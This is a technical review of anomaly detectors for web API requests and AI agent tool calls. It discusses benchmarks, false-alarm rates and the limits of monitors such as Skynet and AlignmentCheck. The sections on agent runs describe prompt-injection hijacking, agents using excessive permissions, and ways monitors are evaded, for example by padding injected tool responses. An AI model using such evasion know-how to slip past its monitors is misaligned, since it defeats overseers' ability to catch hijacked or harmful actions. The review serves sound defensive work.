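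FT-ANN had a precision of 0.9538 and a recall of 0.9954. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.9713. Aharon and colleagues compared it with 14 anomaly detectors of other kinds, all using the same prepared text, and with other nearest-neighbour programs. The table shows some of the results with FastText embeddings.

| Detector | F1 | Precision | Recall | Set-up time, seconds |
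|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact nearest-neighbour search, cosine distance | 0.9725 | 0.9571 | 0.9941 | 0.0005 |
| FT-ANN, which uses the NMSLIB search library | 0.9713 | 0.9538 | 0.9954 | 0.0552 |
| Gaussian mixture, which models normal data as overlapping clusters | 0.9651 | 0.9395 | 0.9931 | 0.1052 |
| HNSW from the hnswlib library, cosine distance | 0.9642 | 0.9414 | 0.9978 | 0.4612 |
| Isolation forest | 0.9419 | 0.9323 | 0.9538 | 0.5734 |
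| Autoencoder, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds data | 0.9389 | 0.9303 | 0.9502 | 75.064 |
| LOF | 0.9350 | 0.9301 | 0.9439 | 1.0486 |

FT-ANN beat all 14 other detectors, but its F1 score was only 0.006 higher than the Gaussian mixture's. Switching HNSW libraries changed the F1 score by slightly more than that. The comparison also favoured FT-ANN, because the researchers tuned its k and left the other detectors at their default settings.

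FT-ANN's F1 score fell slightly when it used embeddings from larger language models, to 0.9675 with BERT and 0.9664 with RoBERTa. Both are neural networks that represent each word in context. Set-up with them took eight to ten times as long.

These times cover training a detector or building an index, so they do not measure how long a gateway would hold each request. Exact search needs almost no set-up and was slightly more accurate than FT-ANN. The training data contain about 1,200 requests per endpoint on average, few enough for an exact search to check quickly.

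### Tuning on attacks and leaving out endpoints

Aharon and colleagues chose FT-ANN's k and thresholds by F1 score, which requires labelled anomalies, although they describe the method as unsupervised and its index contains only normal requests. They tried values of k from 1 to 1,000, and thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for each endpoint. All the anomalous requests in CSIC 2010 are in the test portion, so the researchers probably tuned the detector on the same attacks they used to measure its recall.

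This makes the results optimistic, though it is hard to tell by how much. A threshold that moves in steps of 0.1 can closely fit an endpoint with only a few requests, but not one with thousands. The shop would have to set its thresholds from normal scores alone, and its recall could be well below 0.9954.

The researchers also left out 8 of the 38 endpoints because the log had no normal requests to them, and FT-ANN cannot score a request without normal ones to compare it with. An operator could flag every request to such an endpoint. That would have caught all the attacks on these eight, but in use it would also flag the first legitimate request to any new endpoint. With an agent, the same rule would flag the first call to any new tool.

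### False alarms at realistic attack rates

Aharon and colleagues do not give a false-positive rate, but it can be estimated from their figures. With a recall of 0.9954, FT-ANN would catch about 24,950 of the 25,065 anomalous requests. With a precision of 0.9538, it would also raise about 1,210 false alarms on the 36,000 normal requests, a false-positive rate of about 3.4%.

The true rate may be somewhat lower, because dropping eight endpoints removed some anomalous requests from the test. The researchers also averaged their scores over endpoints, so a rarely used endpoint counts as much as a busy one. This is why the published F1 score is 0.9713, although a precision of 0.9538 and a recall of 0.9954 would normally give 0.974.

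Precision looks high in this test because 41% of the requests are anomalous. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, precision would be about 0.3% by the earlier formula. In a million requests, the operator would catch nearly all of the 100 attacks but also get about 34,000 false alarms. At the same false-alarm rate, the shop would have had about 340 false alarms in its 10,000 logged calls.

Public websites can face a far higher rate of attacks than this. In *Machine learning-assisted virtual patching of web applications*, Betarte, Giménez and colleagues (2018) counted 1,287 attacks among 66,869 requests, or 1.9%, in three days of traffic to a university's website. At that rate, FT-ANN's precision would be about 37%. The shop's tool calls come from its own agent rather than from strangers on the internet, so their base rate of attacks is probably much lower.

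### ATRDF 2023

Aharon and colleagues also tested FT-ANN on ATRDF 2023, a data set from their own university. The version they used has 18 endpoints and includes attacks such as injected database commands, altered cookies and attempts to run code on the server. FT-ANN scored 1.0 on precision, recall and F1.

Of the 14 other detectors, 11 had F1 scores above 0.99, and those 11 caught every attack. Normal and anomalous requests did not overlap in a two-dimensional plot of the embeddings. The test was therefore too easy to show whether nearest-neighbour detection is better than the alternatives.

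ByteDefend Cyber Lab's *datasets* describes ATRDF as four data sets of increasing difficulty. Its baseline for separating malicious from benign requests has an F1 score of 0.968 on the easiest set and 0.837 on the hardest, which adds redirected requests and more types of attack. Aharon and colleagues report only one overall result, so their perfect score does not show how well FT-ANN would do on the hardest set.

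### HTTP2vec and a hidden clue

CSIC 2010 contains a flaw that can make attacks easier to find. *HTTP2vec* (Gniewkowski, Maciejewski and colleagues, 2021) reports that every anomalous request ended with a line feed alone, without the carriage return that should come before it. A detector could therefore separate anomalous requests from normal ones by their line endings, without recognising any attacks. FT-ANN could have benefited only if its text preparation kept this difference. Repeating the test with the same line ending on every request would show whether it did benefit.

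HTTP2vec is an embedding method rather than a one-class detector. The researchers trained a RoBERTa model on the 36,000 normal requests, which took about seven hours on two graphics cards. They used the model to turn each request into 3,072 numbers, then trained ordinary classifiers on those numbers, using labelled normal and anomalous requests.

The best classifier had an F1 score of 0.969 on CSIC 2010. It had to flag 4.2% of the normal requests to catch 99% of the anomalous ones. FT-ANN did about as well without training a classifier on attacks, although it used attacks to choose its settings. But a shared clue, such as the line endings, could be inflating both results.

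Results were worse on traffic from a map website, where the normal requests came from real users. The F1 score was 0.926, and catching 90% of the anomalous requests meant flagging 12% of the normal ones. Gniewkowski and colleagues attribute the worse results to the scanning tool they used to generate attacks, because it also sends many legitimate requests. Some of the apparent misses may therefore have been harmless requests wrongly labelled as anomalous.

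Their review of earlier work also suggests that preparing the text well matters a lot. They cite an F1 score of 0.84 on CSIC 2010 for a system that compressed counts of character pairs with a neural network, then applied isolation forest. With FT-ANN's prepared text, FastText embeddings and separate endpoints, isolation forest reached 0.94. The comparison is loose because the earlier system seems to have used only part of the data, but the gap is much larger than the one between FT-ANN and the Gaussian mixture.

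### One-class web firewalls

A web application firewall inspects requests before they reach a website. Betarte and colleagues built two one-class detectors to improve ModSecurity, a widely used rule-based firewall. Both detectors measure how far a request departs from normal traffic, though neither uses nearest neighbours.

One detector counts words and symbols that a security expert associated with attacks, such as "select", "script" and the semicolon. It fits a Gaussian mixture to the counts in normal requests and raises an alarm when a new request is too far from the centre of every cluster. The researchers trained it on other websites' traffic so that an operator could use it before collecting any data.

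The other detector learns how often short sequences of characters occur in normal requests to the protected site. It treats each field separately, comparing postcodes with other postcodes and names with other names. It replaces every digit with the letter N so that it ignores differences between numbers. Any request with an unknown field raises an alarm.

| Detector | False-positive rate, CSIC 2010 | Recall, CSIC 2010 | False-positive rate, university site | Recall, university site |
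|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModSecurity with standard rules | 23.9% | 34.3% | 38.9% | 72.2% |
| Word counts, trained on other sites | 11.1% | 34.6% | 6.7% | 86.2% |
| Sequences of up to two characters | 0.1% | 94.8% | 5.6% | 97.6% |
| Sequences of up to three characters | 0.5% | 96.1% | 8.0% | 97.5% |
| Sequences of up to five characters | 9.1% | 97.5% | 10.6% | 98.9% |

On CSIC 2010, the two-character version's recall was about 5 percentage points lower than FT-ANN's, but it raised far fewer false alarms. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, its precision would be about 9%, compared with 0.3% for FT-ANN. For most operators, that would be worth the lower recall. However, the two tests differ because Betarte and colleagues adjusted their detector by hand for particular fields and did not report leaving out the eight endpoints.

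The same version's false-positive rate rose from 0.1% on CSIC 2010 to 5.6% on the university's real traffic. Part of the increase may come from the labels. The researchers treated a request as normal if the university's own copy of ModSecurity, which experts had tuned for years, had accepted it, so some of the false alarms could be attacks that the firewall missed. CSIC 2010 is also unusually simple. Betarte and colleagues point out that its requests have only a few fields, which take a limited set of values, and that many requests appear twice, once as GET and once as POST.

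A change of format can make a one-class detector useless. In a third data set, the publishers had replaced addresses, field names and values with random text to protect privacy. The random text contained equals signs and hyphens, which were both on the expert's list, so the word-count detector flagged every normal request.

For free-text fields containing names, cities and addresses, the researchers also supplied typical character frequencies from Spanish Wikipedia articles, so that normal but unfamiliar names would not look strange. This reduced false positives by 3% for three-character sequences. The shop could similarly use ordinary business correspondence to help its detector assess the wording of emails. The researchers checked only single characters in passwords, because almost any combination of characters is normal there.

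### Later work on FT-ANN

*RoBERTa-Augmented Synthesis for Detecting Malicious API Requests* (Aharon, Marbel and colleagues, 2024) adds synthetic web requests to the training data and reports that this improves anomaly detection on public data sets. The method could help with endpoints that have few logged requests, if the synthetic requests resemble real ones.

*API Security Based on Automatic OpenAPI Mapping* (Levi and Dubin, 2026) replaces the nearest-neighbour search with a learned map of the API. Its system, MRG, records which paths, methods and parameters occur in normal traffic. It replaces parts that vary, such as order numbers, with placeholders and records the type of value each one takes. MRG flags any request that does not fit the map.

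If a request fits, an autoencoder checks its content. It learns to rebuild normal requests, so a large error suggests that a request is unusual. The threshold is the 99.99999th percentile of the errors on the training data. With fewer than ten million training requests, this is practically the highest training error. Setting this threshold requires no labelled attacks, unlike setting FT-ANN's thresholds.

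Levi and Dubin report up to 11.4% higher recall than earlier methods such as FT-ANN, and inference more than 20 times as fast. FT-ANN's published recall on CSIC 2010 and ATRDF 2023 is already too high for a gain of that size, so the gain must come from a comparison with another method, a different data set or a new run in which FT-ANN had lower recall. Dubin co-authored the FT-ANN paper and both later papers, so neither later paper is an independent replication.

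### Why web APIs suit the method

A web API usually has a fixed list of endpoints, and each endpoint accepts the same few fields. FT-ANN can therefore compare requests of the same kind, and even a small log can cover much of the normal traffic. MRG also depends on this regularity, and Levi and Dubin acknowledge that MRG needs further work for less structured settings. Among an agent's tool calls, refunds have a similarly fixed form, but searches and emails do not.

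Many fields also have a narrow format. In normal CSIC 2010 requests, the product number field contains a short number. In one attack, it contains database commands to delete the users table, with words and symbols that rarely or never occur in that field. Character fragments, word counts and embeddings can all capture this difference.

A harmful tool call may not contain anything so foreign. The closest equivalent in CSIC 2010 is a request with an ordinary-looking but invalid value, such as the wrong ID number. Aharon and colleagues found that most of the anomalous requests that overlapped with normal ones were mistakes of this kind, with no malicious text.

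Some serious attacks on web APIs also look normal. Levi and Dubin explain that flaws in an API's logic are hard to detect because they involve incorrect behaviour rather than invalid input. For example, a customer may change the order number in a request and receive someone else's order. Like the shop's refund to a stranger's card, this request looks normal because it goes to a familiar endpoint and contains a valid number.

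## Results on recorded agent runs

Nobody appears to have published a test of a k-NN detector fitted only on an agent's normal tool calls. Researchers have tested similar detectors on recorded runs, which are stored traces of finished sessions. Some of these detectors were trained on normal runs and others on labelled attacks, and most score a whole run rather than a single call.

The design exists for other kinds of log. *Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing* (2026) describes a detector that stores clean behaviour data and measures the mean distance from a new snapshot to its five nearest neighbours. It raises an alarm when that mean exceeds the 99.9th percentile of the distances in the training data. But each snapshot consists of three scores from language models, so the detector never compares the text of one tool call with that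 of another.

### A k-NN test on agents' mistakes

The closest test of k-NN on agents is in *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026). The researchers had teams of agents solve puzzles in a simulated escape room, using five different language models. One agent picks out the real clue, another solves the maths or coding problem in it, and a third uses the answer to adjust an instrument. Every puzzle has a known solution, so a program could label each action as right or wrong. The data contained 17,180 actions before the researchers split them into training and test sets, and about 20% were wrong.

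The k-NN detector represented each action with token counts, timings, and an all-MiniLM-L6-v2 embedding of everything the agents had produced up to that point. Its AUROC was 0.488, no better than random scores, which got 0.494. LOF's was lower, at 0.378.

The data that k-NN searched included the wrong actions, so a wrong action could have other wrong actions as close neighbours. One-class detectors avoid this problem because they are trained only on correct actions. Ma and colleagues trained several, using the same features. The best, a one-class support vector machine, reached 0.600, and an autoencoder reached 0.511. A k-NN detector fitted only on correct actions might have scored in the same range, which would still be too low for practical use.

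These mistakes are also harder to detect than many attacks. A wrong sum looks much like a right one, whereas an injected instruction to email customer data to a stranger could stand out more. Embedding the whole history makes detection harder still by diluting the latest action. XGBoost reached 0.878 after training on labelled mistakes, so the features did contain a signal that distance missed.

Both neighbour methods did better when Ma and colleagues calculated AUROC separately for each type of action, averaging 0.55 for k-NN and 0.58 for LOF, although results varied widely between types. Pooling the types probably lowered the scores because some types of action lie far from the rest even when they are correct. This supports FT-ANN's practice of comparing a request only with others to the same endpoint.

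### Distance from the average successful run

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested a simpler distance on agents that serve airline and retail customers, much as the shop's agent does. They embedded the agent's side of each conversation and measured its cosine distance from the average of the successful runs. The test covered 660 runs, 64 of them successful.

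With airline and retail runs pooled, the nearest-neighbour distance detected failed runs with an AUROC of 0.551. Counting the steps in each run gave 0.716, because failed runs tended to be longer. Pooling lowered the distance's AUROC here too, from 0.694 on airline runs alone and 0.612 on retail runs alone. In a smaller set of runs, replacing GPT-4o with a local open model in the role of the customer lowered the AUROC from 0.805 to 0.547.

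In most of the failures, the agent gave up, usually without making any harmful call. Only 66 of the 596 failures contained an action that made the goal unreachable. The test therefore mainly measures how well distance detects unfinished work.

Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) report much better results in *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, which uses two data sets of 4,275 and 894 runs. The failures in these runs include loops and missing details. Support vector data description, which draws a sphere around normal data, reached an accuracy of up to 96%, close to XGBoost's 98%. But a detector can miss most failures and still have high accuracy if failures are rare. Ma and colleagues note that neither data set is public, so other researchers cannot check whether that happened here.

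### How Skynet works

*SKYNET* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best results of any closely related method. Skynet turns a whole run into a graph with a node for each step. Each node records which agent acted, the type of action, the tool and whether the step succeeded. Links represent the order of steps, the delegation of work and the flow of data.

Two neural networks then convert the graph into numbers. One reads the attributes of the steps and produces $h(G)$. The other reads the graph's shape, such as the number of links at each node, and produces $t(G)$. Skynet joins the two lists into one:

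$$z(G) = \left[h(G);\ \sqrt{1.2}\; t(G)\right]$$

Training uses normal runs and artificial variations of them. Some variations are harmless, such as a reworded note or a different order of independent steps. Others break one pattern of normal work, for example by having an agent act outside its role, take data from an unexpected source or retry endlessly. The networks learn to place the harmless versions close to the original run and the broken versions far from it. Skynet's training therefore includes no real attacks, but its designers' expectations about attacks shape its distances. The distances in a k-NN detector using an ordinary sentence embedding do not reflect such expectations.

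After training, Skynet groups the 4,494 normal runs into 150 clusters, averaging about 30 runs each. A new run's score is the squared distance from $z(G)$ to the closest cluster centre, which ranks runs in the same order as the cluster-centre score described earlier. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at a high percentile of the training scores, aiming for a false-positive rate below 1%.

The normal runs came from ETO, an earlier project on training agents, and covered household chores, science experiments and online shopping in simulated environments. Skynet raised five false alarms (0.89%) on 562 normal runs that it had not trained on. With so few alarms, the true rate for runs of this kind could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.1%.

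### Skynet's results

Zhang and colleagues took the anomalous runs from three public benchmarks. Agent-SafetyBench tests agents' safety, AgentErrorBench contains mistakes agents make without being attacked, and ATBench contains both attacks and agents' own failures. The table compares Skynet's recall with that of TraceAegis and Guardian, another graph-based detector.

| Test data | Runs | Skynet | Guardian | TraceAegis |
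|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench, recall | 111 | 100% | 100% | 96.4% |
| AgentErrorBench, recall | 200 | 100% | 100% | 94.5% |
| ATBench, recall | 497 | 82.7% | 18.3% | 34.6% |
| Normal runs, false-positive rate | 562 | 0.89% | 0.18% | 3.38% |

Skynet stands out only on ATBench. A graph autoencoder called F-GAE found slightly more of the anomalies there (84.3%). Its reported false-positive rate was 2.1%, but its reported precision implies a rate of about 8%, so the comparison is uncertain.

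Within ATBench, Skynet's recall depended on the source of the risk.

| Source of risk | Runs found | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect prompt injection | 57 of 77 | 74% |
| The agent's own failures | 102 of 135 | 76% |
| Unreliable information | 52 of 64 | 81% |
| Jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's safety training | 52 of 61 | 85% |
| Corrupted tool responses | 39 of 44 | 89% |
| Instructions planted in a tool's description | 47 of 52 | 90% |
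| Direct prompt injection | 37 of 39 | 95% |
| Malicious tool execution | 25 of 25 | 100% |

Recall was lowest for indirect prompt injection, the attack that most concerns the shop. Zhang and colleagues explain that these runs and the agents' own failures are the most similar to normal runs.

The researchers also tested simpler versions of Skynet in a separate experiment on all 808 anomalous runs. Using one centre instead of 150 lowered recall from 94.8% to 65.6%. Removing either the network that processes the graph's shape or the artificially broken runs lowered recall by only about four percentage points. These smaller drops may be due to chance, because the full version's recall on the same data was 89.4% in the main experiment and 94.8% in this one.

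The large loss with one centre is good evidence that normal agent runs form many distinct groups. It may help explain the weak results of Naagarajan and Streif, who used a single average. A k-NN detector avoids this problem because it keeps every logged example as a reference point. But Zhang and colleagues did not compare 150 centres with a search of all 4,494 runs.

Skynet takes about 0.08 seconds on average to score a finished run. It can also rescore a run after every step, which took about 0.1 seconds on average at the twentieth step, with the slowest 5% taking 0.57 seconds or more. The average delay could be acceptable in a gateway, but the published recall was measured on finished runs, and recall before a harmful call takes effect could be much lower.

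### Anomalies or different data sets

All the normal runs in Skynet's test came from ETO, and all the anomalous runs came from elsewhere. A detector could therefore achieve high recall by flagging runs that did not come from ETO, whether or not they were harmful.

As precautions, Zhang and colleagues converted every run to the same graph format and, for the competing graph detectors, also removed the text and adjusted for the number of nodes and links. But the tools and types of action still differ between a simulated kitchen and an email account. AgentErrorBench has the most in common with the training data because both cover household chores and online shopping, but its runs may come from different models with different prompts.

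The perfect recall on AgentErrorBench is surprising because it covers all 17 types of mistake, including invented facts and misjudged progress, whereas the best one-class detector that Ma and colleagues tested on agents' mistakes had an AUROC of 0.702. Guardian also caught every mistake, with only one false alarm. An easily detected difference between the data sets could explain both results.

Changing only the language model can make a monitor less accurate. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) describes a one-class monitor that predicts each step of a run and raises an alarm when its prediction errors accumulate. Dubey fitted the monitor on normal runs of Qwen2.5 and applied it to Llama 3.1 with matched tasks and tools. The monitor flagged 75% of Llama's normal runs, and its AUROC was 0.527. Refitting it on normal Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885.

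Skynet's recall on ATBench ranged from 74% to 100% depending on the type of risk, so it probably detects more than which data set a run came from. This is weak evidence, because runs with different types of risk may also use different tools.

Running Skynet on ATBench's safe runs would better test whether it detects harm. The benchmark contains 1,000 runs, about half of them safe, but Zhang and colleagues used only the 497 unsafe ones. If Skynet also flagged around 400 of the safe runs, rather than about five, its 82.7% recall would mostly reflect features common to ATBench runs rather than harm.

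Dubey compared safe and unsafe runs within ATBench, using the 604 runs with at least four steps. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.779 and caught 31% of the unsafe runs. It caught 51% of those in which an agent used excessive permissions, but only 4% of those with inaccurate information. A variant that used Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the average while allowing for features that vary together, had an AUROC of 0.457, below chance.

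Skynet would be far ahead of Dubey's monitor if it could find 83% of ATBench's unsafe runs while flagging 1% of the safe ones. A lead that large makes it more likely that Skynet's result is partly due to the difference between data sets.

### Trajectory Guard and TraceAegis

Trajectory Guard, which Advani introduced in 2026, learns from normal runs without labelled anomalies. It converts steps into embeddings, then uses a recurrent autoencoder, which processes a sequence in order. The network is "Siamese", meaning it processes two inputs with the same weights to compare them. Unlike k-NN, it does not search a stored log.

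In Trajectory Guard's main test, 45.5% of the runs were anomalous. Abbasi and colleagues found in their audit that its tests on outside data contained only anomalies. Those tests therefore measured recall but not false alarms, and a detector that flagged every run would have had perfect recall.

TraceAegis learns rules about the structure of past runs and has a language model summarise normal behaviour. It classes a new run as abnormal if the run breaks the learned rules. Liu and colleagues tested it on one benchmark, in which about half the runs were abnormal, and did not test it under changed conditions. In the later test by Zhang and colleagues, its recall was at least 94% on two benchmarks but only 34.6% on ATBench. They gave every detector the same graph data, so TraceAegis may have had less information than it was designed to use.

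### High AUROC with mostly false alarms

The audit by Abbasi and colleagues covers both of these detectors and Skynet. In the eleven evaluations, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test data. No evaluation varied this share, and only four reported a threshold-independent measure such as AUROC. Six did not test on a second benchmark or other data source.

Abbasi and colleagues then ran the missing tests on their own detectors and on AlignmentCheck, the language-model monitor described earlier. None of these is a k-NN detector, and all except AlignmentCheck learned from labelled attacks. Their results are most useful to the shop as a guide to how a detector can fail on data outside its benchmark.

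The detectors were trained on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 artificial runs generated by a Llama model. The runs cover email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical work, and use 103 tools, none of them shared between areas. Attackers hijack the agent in 5,536 runs and fail in another 1,500. The rest are 4,000 ordinary runs and 1,500 "hard negatives", which are harmless but difficult to distinguish from attacks.

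The main test used 831 hijacked runs, 600 ordinary runs and 225 hard negatives. Abbasi and colleagues set each trained detector's threshold to catch 80% of attacks in the training data. They used AlignmentCheck's released rule, which flags a run if the model flags any of its calls.

| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision if 2% of runs are hijacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten behaviour features, such as run length and response length | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
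| Behaviour features and tool counts | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Neural network that reads the order of tools, plus behaviour features | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| Word counts from the full text of each run | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% |

This detector has an AUROC of 0.879, but in 1,000 sessions with 20 hijackings, it would raise about 203 alarms, of which 15 would be correct. A k-NN detector with the same recall and false-positive rate would produce about the same numbers.

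Precision also depends on the kind of harmless run. The classifier with tool counts flagged 11.8% of ordinary runs but 38.7% of hard negatives. Its precision would be 11.7% if all harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. Skynet's false-positive rate of 0.89% comes from routine tasks in simulated environments, so it could be much higher for a support agent that handles unusual but legitimate requests.

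The word-count detector's near-perfect result probably comes from how the Llama model wrote the runs. For example, the string "2026" appears in 74% of ordinary training runs but in only 5% of hijacked ones. Abbasi and colleagues found that removing digits barely changed the result, because many other words also separated the groups.

### Tools missing from the training data

Abbasi and colleagues next tested what happens when an agent uses unfamiliar tools. They measured tool coverage, the share of calls in the test data whose tool appeared in normal training runs. If $\mathcal{V}$ is the set of tools in those training runs and the test runs contain $N$ calls to tools $a_1, \dots, a_N$, coverage is

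$$\kappa = \frac{\#\{i : a_i \in \mathcal{V}\}}{N}$$

They lowered the coverage by hiding a random share of tool names in the test runs, which left everything else unchanged.

| Detector | AUROC, all tools known | AUROC, no tools known | False-positive rate, all tools known | False-positive rate, no tools known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour features | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28.4% | 28.4% |
| Behaviour features and tool counts | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19.2% | 65.7% |
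| Neural network that reads the order of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 4.5% | 73.7% |

The detectors' ranking reversed completely between 78% and 48% coverage, so a detector that looks best in a standard test can become the worst once about half of the calls go to new tools.

The reversal came from inputs unlike those in the detectors' training data. When no tool is known, the classifier's tool counts are all zero, which never happened in training. The classifier then adds the same large amount to every run's attack score. Its remaining weights also rank runs less well, because training fitted them for use with the tool counts. The neural network represents every unknown tool by a special code that was absent from its training data.

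Hiding some tool names during training largely solved the problem for the neural network. Its AUROC was then 0.943 when all tools were known and 0.794 when none were, and its false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%.

A k-NN detector doesn't learn a weight for each tool, but it can fail in a similar way. If it uses one indicator per tool, a call to a new tool differs from every logged call in those indicators. All calls to that tool then get higher scores, harmful or not.

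Sentence embeddings reduce this problem because an unfamiliar tool's name still has a meaning. Abbasi and colleagues tested a trained detector that embedded each step's tool name, arguments and response. They removed one area of work and all its tools from the training data at a time. The detector still ranked runs in the missing area well, with AUROCs from 0.904 to 0.959. But its threshold no longer suited those runs, and false alarms rose from 0.1% to 10.6% for web browsing, while recall fell to 34.5% for banking.

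Resetting the threshold helped only partly. Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabelled runs from the missing area to choose a threshold that restored the original alarm rate. The false-positive rate of the classifier with tool counts fell from between 50% and 72% to between 22% and 31%. The neural network, under a limit suited to a 2% attack rate, caught only 12% to 27% of attacks.

### Results on a second benchmark

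AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark, provides recorded runs of real language models on office, travel, banking and Slack tasks. Abbasi and colleagues used 392 normal runs and 2,294 in which the attacker succeeded. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift, and tool coverage was 7.5%.

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on these runs, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. When the researchers trained the same kinds of detector on other AgentDojo tasks, the AUROCs rose to between 0.741 and 0.996, so detection was learnable. AlignmentCheck, which was trained on neither benchmark, scored 0.930 with Llama and 0.934 with Claude.

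Each benchmark contains clues that don't help on the other. In AgentDojo, five fixed phrases from the attack templates appear in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the normal ones. A rule that looked only for these phrases had an AUROC of 0.998. The phrases also appear in 94.7% of runs in which the attack failed, so the rule detects attacks whether or not they succeed.

In AgentDrift, hijacked runs have shorter tool responses than normal runs, but an attacker who writes part of a response can make it longer. When Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters to each injected response, the recall of the classifier with tool counts fell from 77% to 3%. They did not check whether the longer injections would still persuade an agent. A k-NN detector that uses response length could have the same weakness if normal responses are long.

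Detectors that look for injected text have a similar transfer problem. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) reports that one of them, PIGuard, catches nearly every injection in BIPIA, a collection of emails and other documents, but misses almost every injection in AgentDojo at the same false-positive rate. Detectors built for agents show the reverse pattern.

AgentDojo also has limits as test data. GPT-4o, an older model, produced 81% of the hijacked runs, so a detector trained on AgentDojo might partly learn patterns specific to that model. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains that the strongest agents in the recorded runs mostly refuse the injected instructions, so successful attacks are few and unevenly spread across tasks.

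The transfer failure applies less directly to nearest-neighbour detection, because the shop would fit its detector on its own normal calls and would not depend on patterns learned from another company's attacks. But a score on AgentDrift or AgentDojo would still be a poor guide to the detector's performance at the shop, and features or a value of k chosen on one benchmark could work badly there.

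AlignmentCheck may transfer well because it checks whether each call serves the user's request. It does not read tool responses, so the attack phrases and response lengths cannot directly affect its output. Abbasi and colleagues caution that the result may be optimistic because Meta, which developed AlignmentCheck, evaluated its prompt on AgentDojo.

In a separate test on AgentDojo, *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.843 for a detector that used only the record of the run, 0.909 for AlignmentCheck, and 0.949 for a detector that used a profile of the agent's intent. These results also suggest that information about purpose helps, although none of the detectors used nearest neighbours.

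Even AlignmentCheck would raise mostly false alarms if 2% of sessions were hijacked. With Llama on AgentDojo, it flagged 90% of hijacked runs and 17.3% of normal ones. In 1,000 sessions, it would therefore catch 18 of the 20 hijackings and raise about 170 false alarms, a precision of 9.6%. With Claude, it would catch about as many hijackings and raise 37 false alarms, a precision of 32%, but this estimate is uncertain (20% to 59%) because there were few normal runs. On AgentDrift, the Claude version's precision was 5.4%, so an operator would have to measure the false-positive rate on its own sessions before relying on either version.

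## Normal calls that the log does not contain

Sommer and Paxson (2010), in *Outside the Closed World*, asked why researchers had published so many anomaly detectors for computer networks while operators used so few. They argue that machine learning is better at recognising more of what it has already seen than at finding something new. A detector that learns only from normal examples has to assume a closed world, in which those examples cover everything normal, and this is rarely true of real networks.

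In normal traffic, the amount of data, the length of connections and the mix of applications can all change sharply within seconds or hours, although averages over longer periods are steadier. Errors also do more harm than they do in an online bookshop's recommendations, because a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. The detector measures how unusual an event is, but unusual events are often harmless, and the operator needs to know whether an event breaks the site's own rules. Sommer and Paxson call this difference the semantic gap.

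They advised operators to choose a narrow task and know exactly which attacks to look for, but they did not conclude that anomaly detection is useless. By that advice, the shop should monitor refunds, which have a fixed form, before trying to monitor everything the agent does.

Agents in general are moving towards broader tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which covers 177,000 tools published for the Model Context Protocol, estimates that tools for taking actions grew from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Much of the growth came from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a computer or a browser. These figures are based on downloads, so they may not match the calls agents make. A browser tool accepts almost any request, so a log of its past calls covers little of what an agent might normally do with it next.

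### Estimating what is missing

An operator can estimate how much normal behaviour the log lacks without waiting for that behaviour to occur. The method goes back to Alan Turing and Irving Good's work at Bletchley Park in the 1940s, according to *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023). The quantity of interest is the missing mass, the total probability of all the kinds of call that the log does not contain. If the log holds $n$ calls and $K_1$ kinds occur exactly once, the Good–Turing estimate, as *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) gives it, is

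$$\hat{M} = \frac{K_1}{n}$$

If 300 of the shop's 10,000 logged calls are each the only one of their kind, about 3% of future calls will be of a kind not in the log.

The reasoning resembles leave-one-out scoring. If one call is removed from the log, the other 9,999 lack its kind only if that kind occurs once. Checking every call this way gives $K_1/n$, the share of calls that would have been new to a log of 9,999 calls, which is only one call shorter than the shop's.

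*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that for $n$ independent calls, the average squared error in estimating the missing share is at most $0.6179/n$. For 10,000 calls, that is a typical error of at most 0.8 percentage points. When the missing share is tiny, the error can be large relative to it. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no estimator avoids this for every distribution, so a log may be incomplete even if every kind of call in it appears more than once.

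A detector that flags every new kind of call therefore cannot have a false-positive rate much below 3% at this shop, or about 300 false alarms per 10,000 calls, however good its distance measure is. If the threshold is set for a 1% rate, at least two thirds of the normal calls of new kinds must pass without an alarm, and any attack no farther from the log than those calls will pass too.

### What counts as a kind

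The estimate depends on how finely the shop sorts its calls. If each tool counts as one kind, the log has four kinds, none seen only once, so the estimate is zero. If calls must have exactly the same text to count as the same kind, almost every refund is unique because of its order number, and refunds alone raise the estimate to about 25%.

For a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1, the natural definition uses the threshold. A call is of a new kind if its closest logged call is farther away than $\tau$. Measuring each logged call's distance to the rest of the log then gives

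$$\hat{M}(\tau) = \frac{\#\{i : r_1(x_i) > \tau\}}{n}$$

This is the leave-one-out false-positive rate at threshold $\tau$. If the shop keeps the same log and representation, it can lower this rate only by raising $\tau$, which means treating calls that are less alike as the same kind.

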